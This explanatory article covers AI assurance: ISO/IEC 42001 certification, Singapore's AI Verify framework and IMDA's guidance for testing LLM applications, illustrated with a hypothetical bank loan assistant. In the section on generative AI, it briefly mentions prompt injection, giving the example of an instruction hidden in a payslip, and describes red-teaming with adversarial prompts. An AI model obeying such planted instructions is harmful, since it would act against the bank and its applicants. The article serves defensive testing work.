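# Testing and assurance frameworks for AI systems and their relation to ISO/IEC 42001

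## What is being assessed, against what, and by whom

AI assurance means producing and communicating evidence that justifies confidence in a claim about an AI system, or about an organisation that builds or uses one. Testing frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates both provide such evidence, and people describe both as ways to show that AI is trustworthy, but they cover different things. Testing frameworks, such as Singapore's AI Verify, set out how to examine a particular AI system against stated principles. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, assesses how an organisation manages its AI against the standard's requirements.

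Tools for checking AI systems came after lists of AI principles. In the years before 2020, companies, governments and international bodies published many such lists, including the OECD's in 2019. A typical list included fairness and transparency but didn't specify how to measure them. The international standards committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, set up an advisory group on a management standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 a year later, according to its own history, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

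A hypothetical bank will serve as the example. It uses an AI assistant in its lending: the assistant reads a loan application, looks up the applicant's records and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer decides. The assistant is an application, meaning a deployed product built around one or more AI models, with its data sources, filters and instructions. The bank makes two public claims:

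- "This assistant treats groups of applicants alike."
- "This bank manages its AI responsibly."

### The five parts of an assurance claim

Conformity assessment is the practice of checking things against stated requirements. Its core vocabulary began with the certification of manufactured goods, and ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), contains the current definitions. A reader can use them to break any assurance claim into an object, a specified requirement, an activity, an assessor and a statement.

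The object of assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC's examples include products, processes, services, data, designs, persons, organisations and claims. The object of the bank's first claim is the assistant, which could mean the language model, the whole application, or the version that the bank ran in March with March's instructions. A test of the model alone may miss unfairness that enters through the bank's credit records. The object of the second claim is the bank's management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which the bank sets and pursues objectives for its AI.

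A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed. "Treat groups alike" barely qualifies, because it leaves open which groups and in what respect. Suppose the bank's assistant recommends approval for 600 of 1,000 men and 510 of 1,000 women. The women's approval rate divided by the men's is 0.51/0.60, or 0.85. The assistant passes if the bank has set its threshold, the minimum acceptable value, at 0.80, and fails if the threshold is 0.90.

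The bank might prefer to compare only applicants who would repay. If 700 of the men and 600 of the women would repay, and the assistant recommends approving 595 and 504 of them respectively, the rates are 85% and 84%. These are nearly equal, although the same recommendations gave 0.85 on the first measure. The bank can only estimate this second measure, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Somebody has to choose between the measures, and that choice largely determines what passing the assessment means.

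An assessment scheme is the set of rules that fixes the object, requirements and method of an assessment. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a June 2024 draft of international guidance on such schemes for AI systems, lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to truthfulness. It adds that a property would probably be dropped from the list if nobody could express it as specified requirements, because no one could assess it.

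The activity is what the assessor does, such as testing, which means determining one or more characteristics of the object by following a procedure. Feeding the 2,000 applications to the assistant and computing the ratio is a technical test that produces a number. Comparing that number with a threshold is a further step, although ISO/IEC allow a test report to include an opinion on whether the object meets the requirement. The result also depends on sampling, the selection of material to examine. Last year's applications from city branches may not reliably show how the assistant treats farmers.

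An auditor gathers evidence about an object and judges how far it fulfils requirements that existed before the audit began, whereas a test measures a characteristic of the object. At the bank, an auditor would read the AI policy, interview the person who answers for the assistant, and pull records of what staff did the last time a fairness test came out badly. Much of this consists of process checks, in which the bank uses documents to show whether it followed a stated practice. ISO/IEC name products and services among the things one can audit, so audits are not limited to organisations.

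Inspection means examining an object to determine whether it meets requirements, using professional judgement where those requirements are general. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gives blood tests as an example of testing and regular checks of fire extinguishers as an example of inspection. An inspector at the bank might read a hundred of the assistant's explanations for refusals and judge whether an applicant could understand them.

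Two further activities apply to claims. Verification confirms a claim about something that has already happened, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. AI engineers use the same two words for a stage in building a system, so readers need to check which meaning applies when a report calls an assistant "validated".

An assessor can be a first, second or third party. A first party provides the object being assessed or is that object. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If the bank bought its assistant from a software vendor, the vendor's fairness test is first-party and the bank's own test before purchase is second-party. ISO/IEC still count an internal audit as first-party when an external consultant conducts it on the organisation's behalf and under its control.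 They count regulators that enforce consumer protection law as second parties because these regulators represent users.

Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that is paid by the bank and hopes to keep it as a client can be independent and still have a reason to prefer a good result.

The last part is the statement of conformity. Somebody reviews the evidence, decides whether it demonstrates that the object fulfils the requirements, and if so issues the statement. Issuing it is called declaration when a first party does it and certification when a third party does it; the vocabulary has no term for when a second party does it. The range of objects or characteristics that a statement covers is its scope, so a certificate for the bank's mortgage division does not cover its credit cards. Assessors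 repeat their checks to keep a statement valid, which is called surveillance, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw the statement. A statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee. A test report alone is not a statement of conformity, since it may give results without any decision on whether the requirements are met.

### Two claims with different objects

Here are the bank's two claims with all five parts filled in. The entries are one possible choice among many.

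| Part | "This assistant treats groups of applicants alike" | "This bank manages its AI responsibly" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The assistant, in a named version | The bank's management system for AI |
| Specified requirement | Women's approval rate is at least 0.80 of men's | The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Activity | Technical test on a sample of applications | Audit of documents, records and interviews |
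| Assessor | The bank's data scientists (first party) | A certification body (third party) |
| Statement | Declaration, with the test report attached | Certificate with a stated scope |

Suppose the auditor correctly concludes that the bank has a policy, a named owner for the assistant and a fairness test every six months, and that it keeps the results. The ratio in the latest test may still be 0.70. A well-run bank can find unfairness, log it and assign someone to it, yet still be months away from fixing it.

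Conversely, a system can test well even if the organization using it does not manage its AI. Suppose a bank where nobody is responsible for AI buys an assistant from a careful vendor, and the assistant scores 0.97 on a test. That score is accurate on the day of the test. But when the vendor later replaces the underlying model, nobody at the bank reruns the test, so the 0.97 describes a version the bank no longer uses.

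Evidence about the assistant can support a claim about the bank, and the reverse, but only with an extra step of argument. A series of dated test reports on the assistant helps an auditor see that the bank does test it. Proof that the bank retests after each change gives some reason to think that the assistant's score from last month still holds. Without that extra step, a reader would be wrong to treat a certificate for the bank as a finding about the assistant.

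A June 2024 ISO/IEC draft separates requirements that the AI system fulfils from management system requirements that the organisation using it fulfils. A conformity assessment scheme may draw on both. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a later draft guide to schemes of every kind, has separate annexes for product certification, management system certification, inspection and testing, and another for schemes that combine several types of object.

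### Certification and accreditation

A certificate gives little assurance if the certifier is incompetent, so certifiers can themselves be accredited. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific assessment activities. The accreditation body examines the certifier, which in turn examines the bank. Neither the bank nor its assistant can hold accreditation in this sense.

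Accreditation covers only "specific activities", and the standard depends on the activity. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, lists ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems and 17065 for certifiers of products. Accreditation to audit management systems therefore does not show that a firm is competent to measure whether a loan assistant is fair.

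Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, but a buyer needs some other reason to trust one. ISO does not certify anyone, so "ISO-certified" means that an outside body has issued a certificate against a standard published by ISO. Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international organisation of accreditation bodies, has taken over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation.

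### Principles, guidelines, frameworks and standards

The documents that might supply specified requirements differ in how much they leave undecided. Their titles are a weak guide to this because the terms for such documents are used loosely.

A principle states a value, such as "AI should be fair", but is too general to test the loan assistant against. A guideline recommends a way of acting on the principle, such as comparing a lender's approval rates across groups, but doesn't require it. A framework organises principles and recommended practices, often with questions to answer and sometimes with tests to run. Any government, company or research group can publish a framework. A standard, in the sense that applies to ISO/IEC 42001, is a document that a recognised standards body has approved through a formal procedure.

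Not every standard contains requirements. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements, so a certifier can check a bank against them. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, contains only guidance, so a bank can follow it closely but cannot be certified against it. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Who writes the standards

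ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share the work on international AI standards. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee for AI is SC 42. JTC 1 proposed SC 42 in 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. ANSI provides its secretariat. Outside organisations can follow the work through formal liaisons, and ISO's current list includes the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and ISO's own committee on conformity assessment, the source of the definitions above.

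SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO reported that the committee had published six standards, was developing 22 more and had 31 participating members. ISO now lists 59 of the committee's standards as contributing to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals.

A draft ISO standard goes through several votes before publication, according to ISO's guide to its procedure. A proposal needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must commit to the work and nominate experts. Those experts write the working drafts as individuals, not as national delegates. The national bodies then comment on a committee draft until they reach consensus. All full ISO members, including countries that took no part in the drafting, can then vote in a three-month ballot, which is followed by a final two-month yes-or-no vote.

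Both of these ballots pass only if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The second condition can be harder to meet. If 31 participating members voted and nobody else did, 23 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but the eight against would be 26% of the total, and the text would go back to the committee.

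These votes measure agreement among national bodies. If the bodies cannot agree on a requirement, it is likely to be worded more generally or left out. Approval does not depend on a trial showing that organisations that follow the text end up with fairer or safer AI. National bodies can also write their own standards, and a government that wants a testing framework sooner can publish one without an international ballot.

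## Turning principles into checks: Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework, with free software, for checking a company's AI system against 11 principles. Two Singapore agencies developed it: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates the digital industry, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the data protection law. The bank could apply the framework to its loan assistant, although most of the questions would be about how the bank's staff built and ran the assistant.

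### From principle to evidence

The current version is IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025). Under each principle, it lists outcomes the company should achieve. Each outcome has one or more processes, the steps that lead to it, and each process has evidence that the company took the step, either a document or values from a technical tool. The numbers give the principle, outcome and process in that order, so 7.5.1 is the first process under the fifth outcome of principle 7, fairness. A label shows whether a process applies to generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, to traditional AI, which mostly classifies cases or predicts numbers, or to both.

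For every process, the company ticks Yes, No or N/A (not applicable) and can explain its answer in a text box headed "elaboration". AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), which is about an invented company, explains the answers. Yes means documentary evidence exists. No means the company has not implemented the process and may need to assess or reduce a risk. The company should revisit its N/A answers if the model or its surroundings change.

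The 2025 document contains 112 processes. Five are labelled "technical testing", meaning that the evidence is a measured result, and the other 107 are process checks.

| Principle | What it concerns | Processes | Technical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling affected people about the system | 13 | None |
| Explainability | Finding what led to an output | 2 | Traditional AI |
| Reproducibility | Getting consistent results that others can obtain again | 12 | None |
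| Safety | Preventing harm to people | 17 | Generative AI |
| Security | Protecting the system and its data from unauthorised access | 14 | None |
| Robustness | Working despite attacks and unexpected input | 10 | Both |
| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | 11 | Both |
| Data governance | Managing the quality, origin and lawful use of data | 6 | None |
| Accountability | Making people answerable for the system | 16 | None |
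| Human agency and oversight | Letting people step in and override | 9 | None |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Benefiting people and the planet | 2 | None |

For traditional AI, AI Verify has technical tests for explainability, robustness and fairness. These three principles also have process checks, while the other eight are assessed only through documents.

Some process checks involve measurement. Under 3.6.1, for example, the company feeds the same input to the system several times and checks that the outputs stay within limits that the system's owner accepts. The evidence is the company's own record of the results, so the completed checklist shows a Yes rather than the number a technical test would produce.

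### One documentary item and one measured item

Process 1.1.1, on transparency, is a typical documentary item. Under Outcome 1.1, the company should find suitable points in the system's life to inform users and other affected people about its purpose, limitations and risks "in an accessible manner". This applies "where possible", and the framework lists intellectual property, safety and system integrity as reasons for withholding information. To work towards the outcome, the company designs an "in-house policy on communication to consumers" that sets out its principles for transparency. The policy itself serves as the evidence, under the heading "Internal documentation (e.g., policy document)".

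If the bank has written such a policy, it answers Yes to 1.1.1, which shows that it has thought about what to tell loan applicants. Checks 1.1.2 and 1.1.4 use actual correspondence to establish whether the bank told any applicant that an AI system had read the application, and a bank could answer No to both after answering Yes to 1.1.1.

Fairness has two measured items, one for each kind of AI. For traditional AI, outcome 7.1 is a "quantitative analysis to measure algorithmic fairness" that compares the model's predictions with what actually happened (the ground truth). Under process 7.1.1, the owner chooses one or more fairness metrics for a sensitive feature, such as gender, and measures how error rates differ between groups. The evidence is "values obtained from technical tools".

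Several process checks prepare for this test. The company identifies its sensitive features (7.6.1), where feasible consults the affected communities on what fairness should mean (7.7.1), and documents how it selected its metrics (7.5.1). The framework lists ten possible metrics for classification alone.

The choice can change the result. Suppose that a conventional credit model at the bank produced the recommendations described earlier: it approves 600 of 1,000 men and 510 of 1,000 women, including 595 of the 700 men and 504 of the 600 women who would repay. Three of the metrics then give these values:

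| Metric | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate: share of good borrowers whom the model approves | 85.0% | 84.0% | 1.0 points |
| False discovery rate: share of approved applicants who would not repay | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.3 points |
| False omission rate: share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 26.3% | 19.6% | 6.7 points |

The model appears to treat men and women almost equally on the top two rows, but on the bottom row a refused man is noticeably more likely than a refused woman to have been a good borrower. All three numbers are correct, and the bank may report whichever metric it has selected. It has only estimates of the true positive and false omission rates, since both depend on the applicants it refused.

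For generative AI, the measured item is 7.2.1, under outcome 7.2, which calls for testing for "possible harms against individuals or groups". The company picks benchmarks that suit the use, prepares prompts likely to draw out harmful or toxic answers, and has people deliberately attack the system (red-teaming). The company's own stakeholders, such as the product manager and the risk team, then decide whether the scores are acceptable. The framework suggests running these tests with Project Moonshot, the Foundation's separate tool for testing generative AI.

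Both measured items have the same three tick-boxes as the documentary one. A Yes at 7.1.1 records that the company ran a fairness test, but only the attached values show how the model performed.

### What the software does

The AI Verify Toolkit runs the technical tests for traditional AI and records the answers to the process checks. A company installs it on its own machines, so its model and data stay in-house. A full report requires the model, data to test it on, and the completed checklist. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*, some tests also need a file with the true outcomes, or a background dataset that represents the wider population.

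The company can supply the model as a file, as a "pipeline" that includes the steps for preparing the data, or through a connection to a running system. AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs* state that uploaded models must be certain classifiers or regression models built with one of five common programming libraries, and that the model and the test data can each be at most 4 gigabytes. Classifiers assign a category, such as "will default", and regression models predict a quantity, such as a loss in dollars. The toolkit accepts tables of data and, for models supplied as pipelines, images.

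The testing is black-box: the software works from what goes into the model and what comes out, without examining its inner workings. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes the methods for the three principles:

- **Fairness.** For classifiers the software computes any of eight error-rate metrics for each group and compares the groups.
- **Explainability.** One method uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, to estimate how much each input feature contributes to the predictions. Two others trace how the average prediction moves as one feature changes.
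- **Robustness.** The software alters the test data, by an attack algorithm for tables or by effects such as blurring for images, and compares the model's accuracy before and after.

The Foundation recommends testing on 100 data points because larger samples take longer to compute. That is a small sample for a fairness test. If two groups have 50 people each and the model is right about 85% of the time for both, chance will often produce a gap of several percentage points in measured accuracy, and occasionally one of more than ten. A careful reader would check the sample size before drawing conclusions from a small gap.

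### What a report contains

The dummy report is 71 pages long and covers a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. It opens with a summary of how many technical tests ran and how the company answered the process checks. That version had 85 checks, and the answers were 32 Yes, 29 No and 24 N/A. A short section on each principle then gives the unmet criteria, what they could mean and some recommendations. An annex lists every check with its answer and elaboration.

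In the robustness test, the model's accuracy falls from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data. The model makes a yes-or-no prediction, so even 50% is no better than a coin toss. The accompanying text says the model "may not be robust", calls the drop large and suggests remedies. Yet the summary page counts this test among three out of three "successfully run", which means only that the software finished the calculation.

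The fairness test compares two gender groups and finds gaps of 0.006 to 0.04 on two metrics, where zero is ideal. The template recommends no further action if the company considers the gap negligible and acceptable. In the explainability test, gender and race are among the eight features that drive the predictions. The template advises on how far the company should share those factors with stakeholders, but leaves the question of whether a lender may use race at all to the company and the law.

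The report therefore contains no overall grade. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says there is "no pass or fail" because AI Verify does not define ethical standards. The Foundation counts a report as an "AI Verify Report" only if the toolkit generated it in accordance with the framework and it has not been modified. Readers can rely on two such reports having the same structure, but cannot assume that the systems tested met the same standard.

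### From pilot to generative AI

PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (July 2021) set out the design as a "minimum viable product", an early version for users to try, with 12 principles and five components: definitions, testable criteria, testing processes, metrics and thresholds. Singapore launched it as an international pilot in May 2022, after ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, had tested it or commented on it.

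In June 2023 IMDA released the code as open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it with industry. The Foundation's premier members now include Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and IMDA. The 2023 version covered the same 11 principles as the current one but could not test generative AI. In April 2025 the toolkit gained Veritas, a set of fairness and transparency checks for financial institutions. On 29 May 2025 IMDA extended the framework to generative AI, adding processes for tasks such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing illegal output.

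Most published evidence of use comes from case studies on the Foundation's own website. Singapore Airlines tried the framework on Joey, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources. AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success* reports that the toolkit did not support the chatbot's language model, so the airline relied on the framework and the process checks where it could. The airline then began testing against the relevant principles at different stages of development and improved its model card, which describes a model's purpose and limits.

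The toolkit could test a model from X0PA, a recruitment software company, that predicts which candidates a client will shortlist. AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring* reports that X0PA spent about two weeks learning what the toolkit needed, then built a data preparation routine that lets it check for bias at any time and that it still uses for fairness checks. IBM piloted the framework on credit risk. In AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*, the company calls the science behind such tests "nascent". STRIDES Digital, part of a Singapore transport group, predicts whether electric-vehicle chargers are occupied, and built the framework into its AI development.

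These accounts make it plausible that the checklist changes how firms work, but they are weaker evidence about the resulting systems. Neither the airline's account nor X0PA's gives a test score from before or after using the checklist. A foundation that promotes the framework also has little reason to publish accounts from firms that gave up on it.

### Objections to the design

Companies assess themselves, and their reports contain the answers and elaborations but not the underlying documents, so an outsider cannot tell a thorough policy from a one-page memo. N/A is the easiest answer to misuse, because a company can use it to skip a question without admitting a gap. In the dummy report, the fictional lender answers N/A to having a communication policy for consumers, which is surprising for a company that screens loan applicants, though the explanation beside it is only placeholder text.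 Publication is also voluntary, so a company can withhold poor results.

The framework's intended users include external auditors, and AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the toolkit as suitable for both self-assessment and independent testing. An auditor who sees the documents can give a Yes much more weight. But the framework doesn't require companies to hire one, and the Foundation's new scheme for accrediting testing firms covers only technical testing, not the process checks that make up most of the list.

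A more serious difficulty is that a company can pass a check with documents that do not reflect what people do. Under 10.3.1, a company defines the role of the human who oversees the system, and the evidence is something like a procedure manual. According to the bank's manual, a loan officer decides every case. Suppose the officer spends a few seconds on each case and follows the assistant's recommendation in 995 of 1,000. The manual would still justify a Yes, even though the officer barely oversees the system.

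In this case, the framework also provides a way to find out. The logs under 3.4.1 can show whether a person accepted or rejected each recommendation, and under 10.3.2 the company monitors how often people override a generative system. Anyone with access to those records could calculate the override rate. But the process check is complete once the records exist, whatever they show. Other questions require documents, because no test of a model will reveal whether customers have a way to report harm (1.6.1) or whether anyone has a plan for switching the system off safely (9.4.1).

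There is also no standard unit for accountability or human agency, and where metrics do exist, as for fairness, there is no agreement on which to use or what value is good enough. The PDPC acknowledged this at the start, in a 2021 paper that included thresholds among the framework's five components. It conceded that thresholds "often do not exist" and promised to develop "meaningful and context-specific" ones. The framework now has four elements (principles, outcomes, processes and evidence) and no longer includes thresholds. In the 2023 checklist, the repeatability check included a statistical formula for how far repeated results could differ. The 2025 version refers instead to whatever limits the owner accepts.

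### Why it is voluntary and ungraded

IMDA gives its reasons mostly in the launch documents. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), a joint release with IMDA and the PDPC, describes self-testing as a way to "maintain commercial requirements" while giving companies a common basis for declaring results. It adds that AI Verify validates a developer's claims about a system but does not guarantee that the system is safe or free of bias. On this view a grade would be out of place, because the test checks whether the system performs as its owner claims.

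*Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an essay written on Singapore's behalf for the OECD's AI policy site at the launch, also argued that AI principles may be universal, but culture and geography affect how people interpret them, which counts against a single pass mark for every country. It added that because testing was new, IMDA wanted many companies to use the tool first, so that industry benchmarks could develop from their experience. The essay anticipated independent testers and bodies that would certify claims about the performance of AI models. In *AI Verify*, an outside analysis from the pilot period, the Future of Privacy Forum described Singapore's general approach to AI regulation as "light-touch".

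The case against a universal grade is strong for fairness. In the bank's figures, one model does well on one reasonable metric and less well on another, and a lender and a hospital may have good reasons to choose different metrics. A premature pass mark could also lead companies to tune their systems to a single number.

The same reasoning does not explain why a company need not commit to its own threshold. Process 7.9.1, on monitoring "threshold violations of fairness metrics" after release, assumes that the owner has set one. But none of the fairness processes requires the owner to set it before the test or state it in the report. If the bank learns that its gap is 6.7 points and only then decides that anything under 8 is acceptable, its report will look the same as if it had chosen 8 in advance. A buyer or regulator who receives an AI Verify report can partly make up for this by asking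 which metric and threshold the company chose, and when.

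## Testing generative AI applications and agents

The AI Verify toolkit cannot test the bank's loan assistant, which is built around a text-generating large language model (LLM). IMDA published a separate guide for such applications in January 2026, drawing on a pilot in which outside firms tested 17 real applications. A second guide, published in October 2026, covers agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.

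### Why test the whole application

Much of the work on testing generative AI has concerned the safety of the underlying models. In its main report on the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why this is not enough. The first is context, because a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk, even if both use the same model. The second is complexity, because an application connects the model to existing data and systems, any of which can fail.

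An application can be safer or less safe than its model. At the bank, the model might summarise every document correctly while the assistant fetches the wrong applicant's records. But a filter may also stop a harmful answer that the model alone would have given.

### Five risks

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary and mainly concerns tests that a company runs between building an application and releasing it. The company identifies the relevant risks, sets thresholds, runs the tests, and assesses whether the results meet the thresholds. The kit covers the five risks that IMDA considers most common for businesses.

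| Risk | Example at the bank | What tests of the output measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The assistant reports an income that appears nowhere in the records | Correct answers within the application's subject, and suitable responses outside it |
| Bias in decision making | It recommends refusal more often for one group | Differences between groups, and the effect of changing one personal attribute |
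| Undesirable content | It writes an insulting explanation | How often harmful content appears and how easily a user can draw it out |
| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's debts | Which sensitive data escape, how often and how easily |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | It obeys an instruction that an applicant hid in a payslip | Resistance to attacks typed by the user or planted in documents |

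When companies use the kit to test for undesirable content and data leakage, they also test whether the application is still helpful, because an application that refuses every question leaks nothing but is useless.

To decide which of the five risks to test most, IMDA suggests that a company list the ways people will use the application, check which risks apply to each, and concentrate on those that could lead to a breach of the law, damage the company's reputation, or affect someone's safety or life opportunities. CREX, a startup whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, ranked wrong figures as its top risk. It also worried that someone might prompt the platform into reporting zero emissions.

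Parity testing and perturbation testing can give conflicting results about bias. Parity testing compares results across groups of applicants. Perturbation testing changes an attribute, such as the applicant's gender, and checks whether the recommendation changes. Suppose the assistant ignores ethnicity but marks down applicants from certain postcodes, where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Changing the stated ethnicity would have no effect, but approval rates could still differ widely between ethnic groups.

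### Checking the output and the parts

Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks whether its final answers are good enough. Component testing examines the application's parts: the input and output filters, the standing instructions, the model, and any system that retrieves documents for the model to use. A tester can run a part on its own, or remove it and see how the application's results change.

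Component tests help locate the fault when an application gives a bad result, but IMDA recommends them for good results too. An application may answer correctly even though it retrieved irrelevant documents. The loan assistant might correctly recommend refusing an applicant, but only because it misread their debts, while overlooking a missed payment that would have justified the refusal. An output test would count this as a success, although the same misreading could harm another applicant.

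For long free-text answers, the kit suggests splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one. Precision is the share of the application's claims that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. If a loan file contains ten relevant facts and the assistant's summary makes eight claims, seven of them accurate, its precision is 7/8, or 88%, and its completeness is 7/10, or 70%. Neither number reflects whether the missing facts are trivial or important, such as a second mortgage.

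### Benchmarks, red teaming and Project Moonshot

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of prompts, a metric such as the percentage of correct answers, and an evaluator that scores the responses. The evaluator may be a simple rule, a person, or another language model ("LLM-as-a-judge"). IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The prompts should resemble real use, so a benchmark for a chatbot should include conversational questions as well as multiple-choice ones.

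Benchmarks suit problems that the tester can anticipate. In red teaming, people or software look for other problems by probing the application and adapting to what it does, often over several turns of conversation. The probing need not be hostile. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries probe language models in their own languages. They found cultural bias in ordinary use as well as under attack. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in answers about women and caregiving.

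Project Moonshot, the Foundation's open-source software, runs both kinds of test. According to FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*, IMDA is gradually adding the kit's recommended methods to Moonshot, starting with seven baseline tests during the 2025 consultation. Moonshot pairs each dataset with a suitable metric and evaluator. For a harmful-content benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, Moonshot's developers chose an evaluator that misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives they considered, though users can substitute their own.

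When the kit appeared, IMDA was still developing its benchmarks for Singaporean facts, law and undesirable content. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leakage because each company has its own definition of fairness and its own sensitive data. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that builds on the kit.

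### Setting the threshold

IMDA rejects a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a customer enquiry service, so each company sets its own thresholds. Unlike the AI Verify checklist, IMDA's Starter Kit advises companies to set them before testing, so that they cannot adjust them to fit the results. Companies may revise a threshold afterwards if they can justify it, for example because they have added another safeguard. A reader would need both the original and the revised figure to judge whether the company had relaxed the threshold just to pass.

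Some thresholds are "hard gates". For content such as terrorist material, no failures on a benchmark are acceptable, and regulation may set other values. Where no absolute value exists, a company can compare the application with human performance, similar products, its underlying model or its own previous version. These comparisons are only as good as their reference point. If a bank's loan officers have treated one group unfairly for years, an AI assistant that matches their decisions will meet the threshold and continue the unfairness.

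Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two approaches. It offers 1,600 prompts and has a default pass threshold of 95% safe responses, so an application that received all the prompts could give 80 unsafe answers and pass. But even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation.

A numerical threshold also depends on how a company expresses the result. Suppose the bank runs a new test on two groups of 1,000 applicants. The assistant recommends approval for 600 in group A and 520 in group B. The bank could report this in either of two ways:

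- The ratio of the rates is 0.52/0.60, or 0.87. The assistant passes a rule that requires at least 0.80.
- The gap between the rates is 60% − 52%, or 8 percentage points. The assistant fails a rule that allows at most 5.

Neither rule is always stricter. If the approval rates were 10% and 6%, the assistant would pass the second rule because the gap would be only 4 points, but it would fail the first because the ratio would be 0.60.

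The 8-point gap is itself an estimate, since another 2,000 applicants would give a somewhat different figure. If the applicants are random samples of their groups, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 3.7 to 12.3 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap about 95% of the time. This one excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It does include 5, so although the assistant's measured gap fails the second rule, its true gap may still be within the limit. With the same approval rates but only 100 applicants in each group, the interval would run from −5.7 to 21.7 points, too wide to show which group does better. A useful threshold therefore also specifies the sample size and whether the limit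 applies to the estimate or to the whole interval.

### A pilot with 17 applications

IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how companies test applications in practice. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Some organisations found their own partners, and the Foundation paired the rest. Each application had to be live or on its way to release, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it. The tests had to examine the application and not just its model.

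Sixteen of the applications were in use, including seven in beta or limited to a small group. Twelve served the organisation's own staff and five served external users. Twelve had a human in the loop. Most deployers worried chiefly about inaccuracy, followed by breaches of the rules in their field and harmful content.

IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the scores, so the pilot provides good evidence about the practical difficulties of testing but almost none about how well the applications performed. The participants also volunteered, so they may have been more confident or better organised than other companies.

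**Medical reports.** Changi General Hospital had an application that read colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracted eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommended follow-up under American guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe compared the application's output for about 100 past reports with medical experts' answers, checking the facts and the recommendation separately. Some recommendations were right even though the application had extracted a fact wrongly, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Extracting the facts one at a time also appeared to be significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once. Testing only the recommendation would have revealed neither problem. The team considered 100 reports too few to capture the variety of real ones.

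Two firms tested AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts on six kinds of harmful content, and an AI judge scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary conversations per topic to look for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. Guardrails AI had to adjust its AI judges over three or four rounds before they matched the criteria agreed with the airport. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the industry has no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport interpreted the results against its own expectations.

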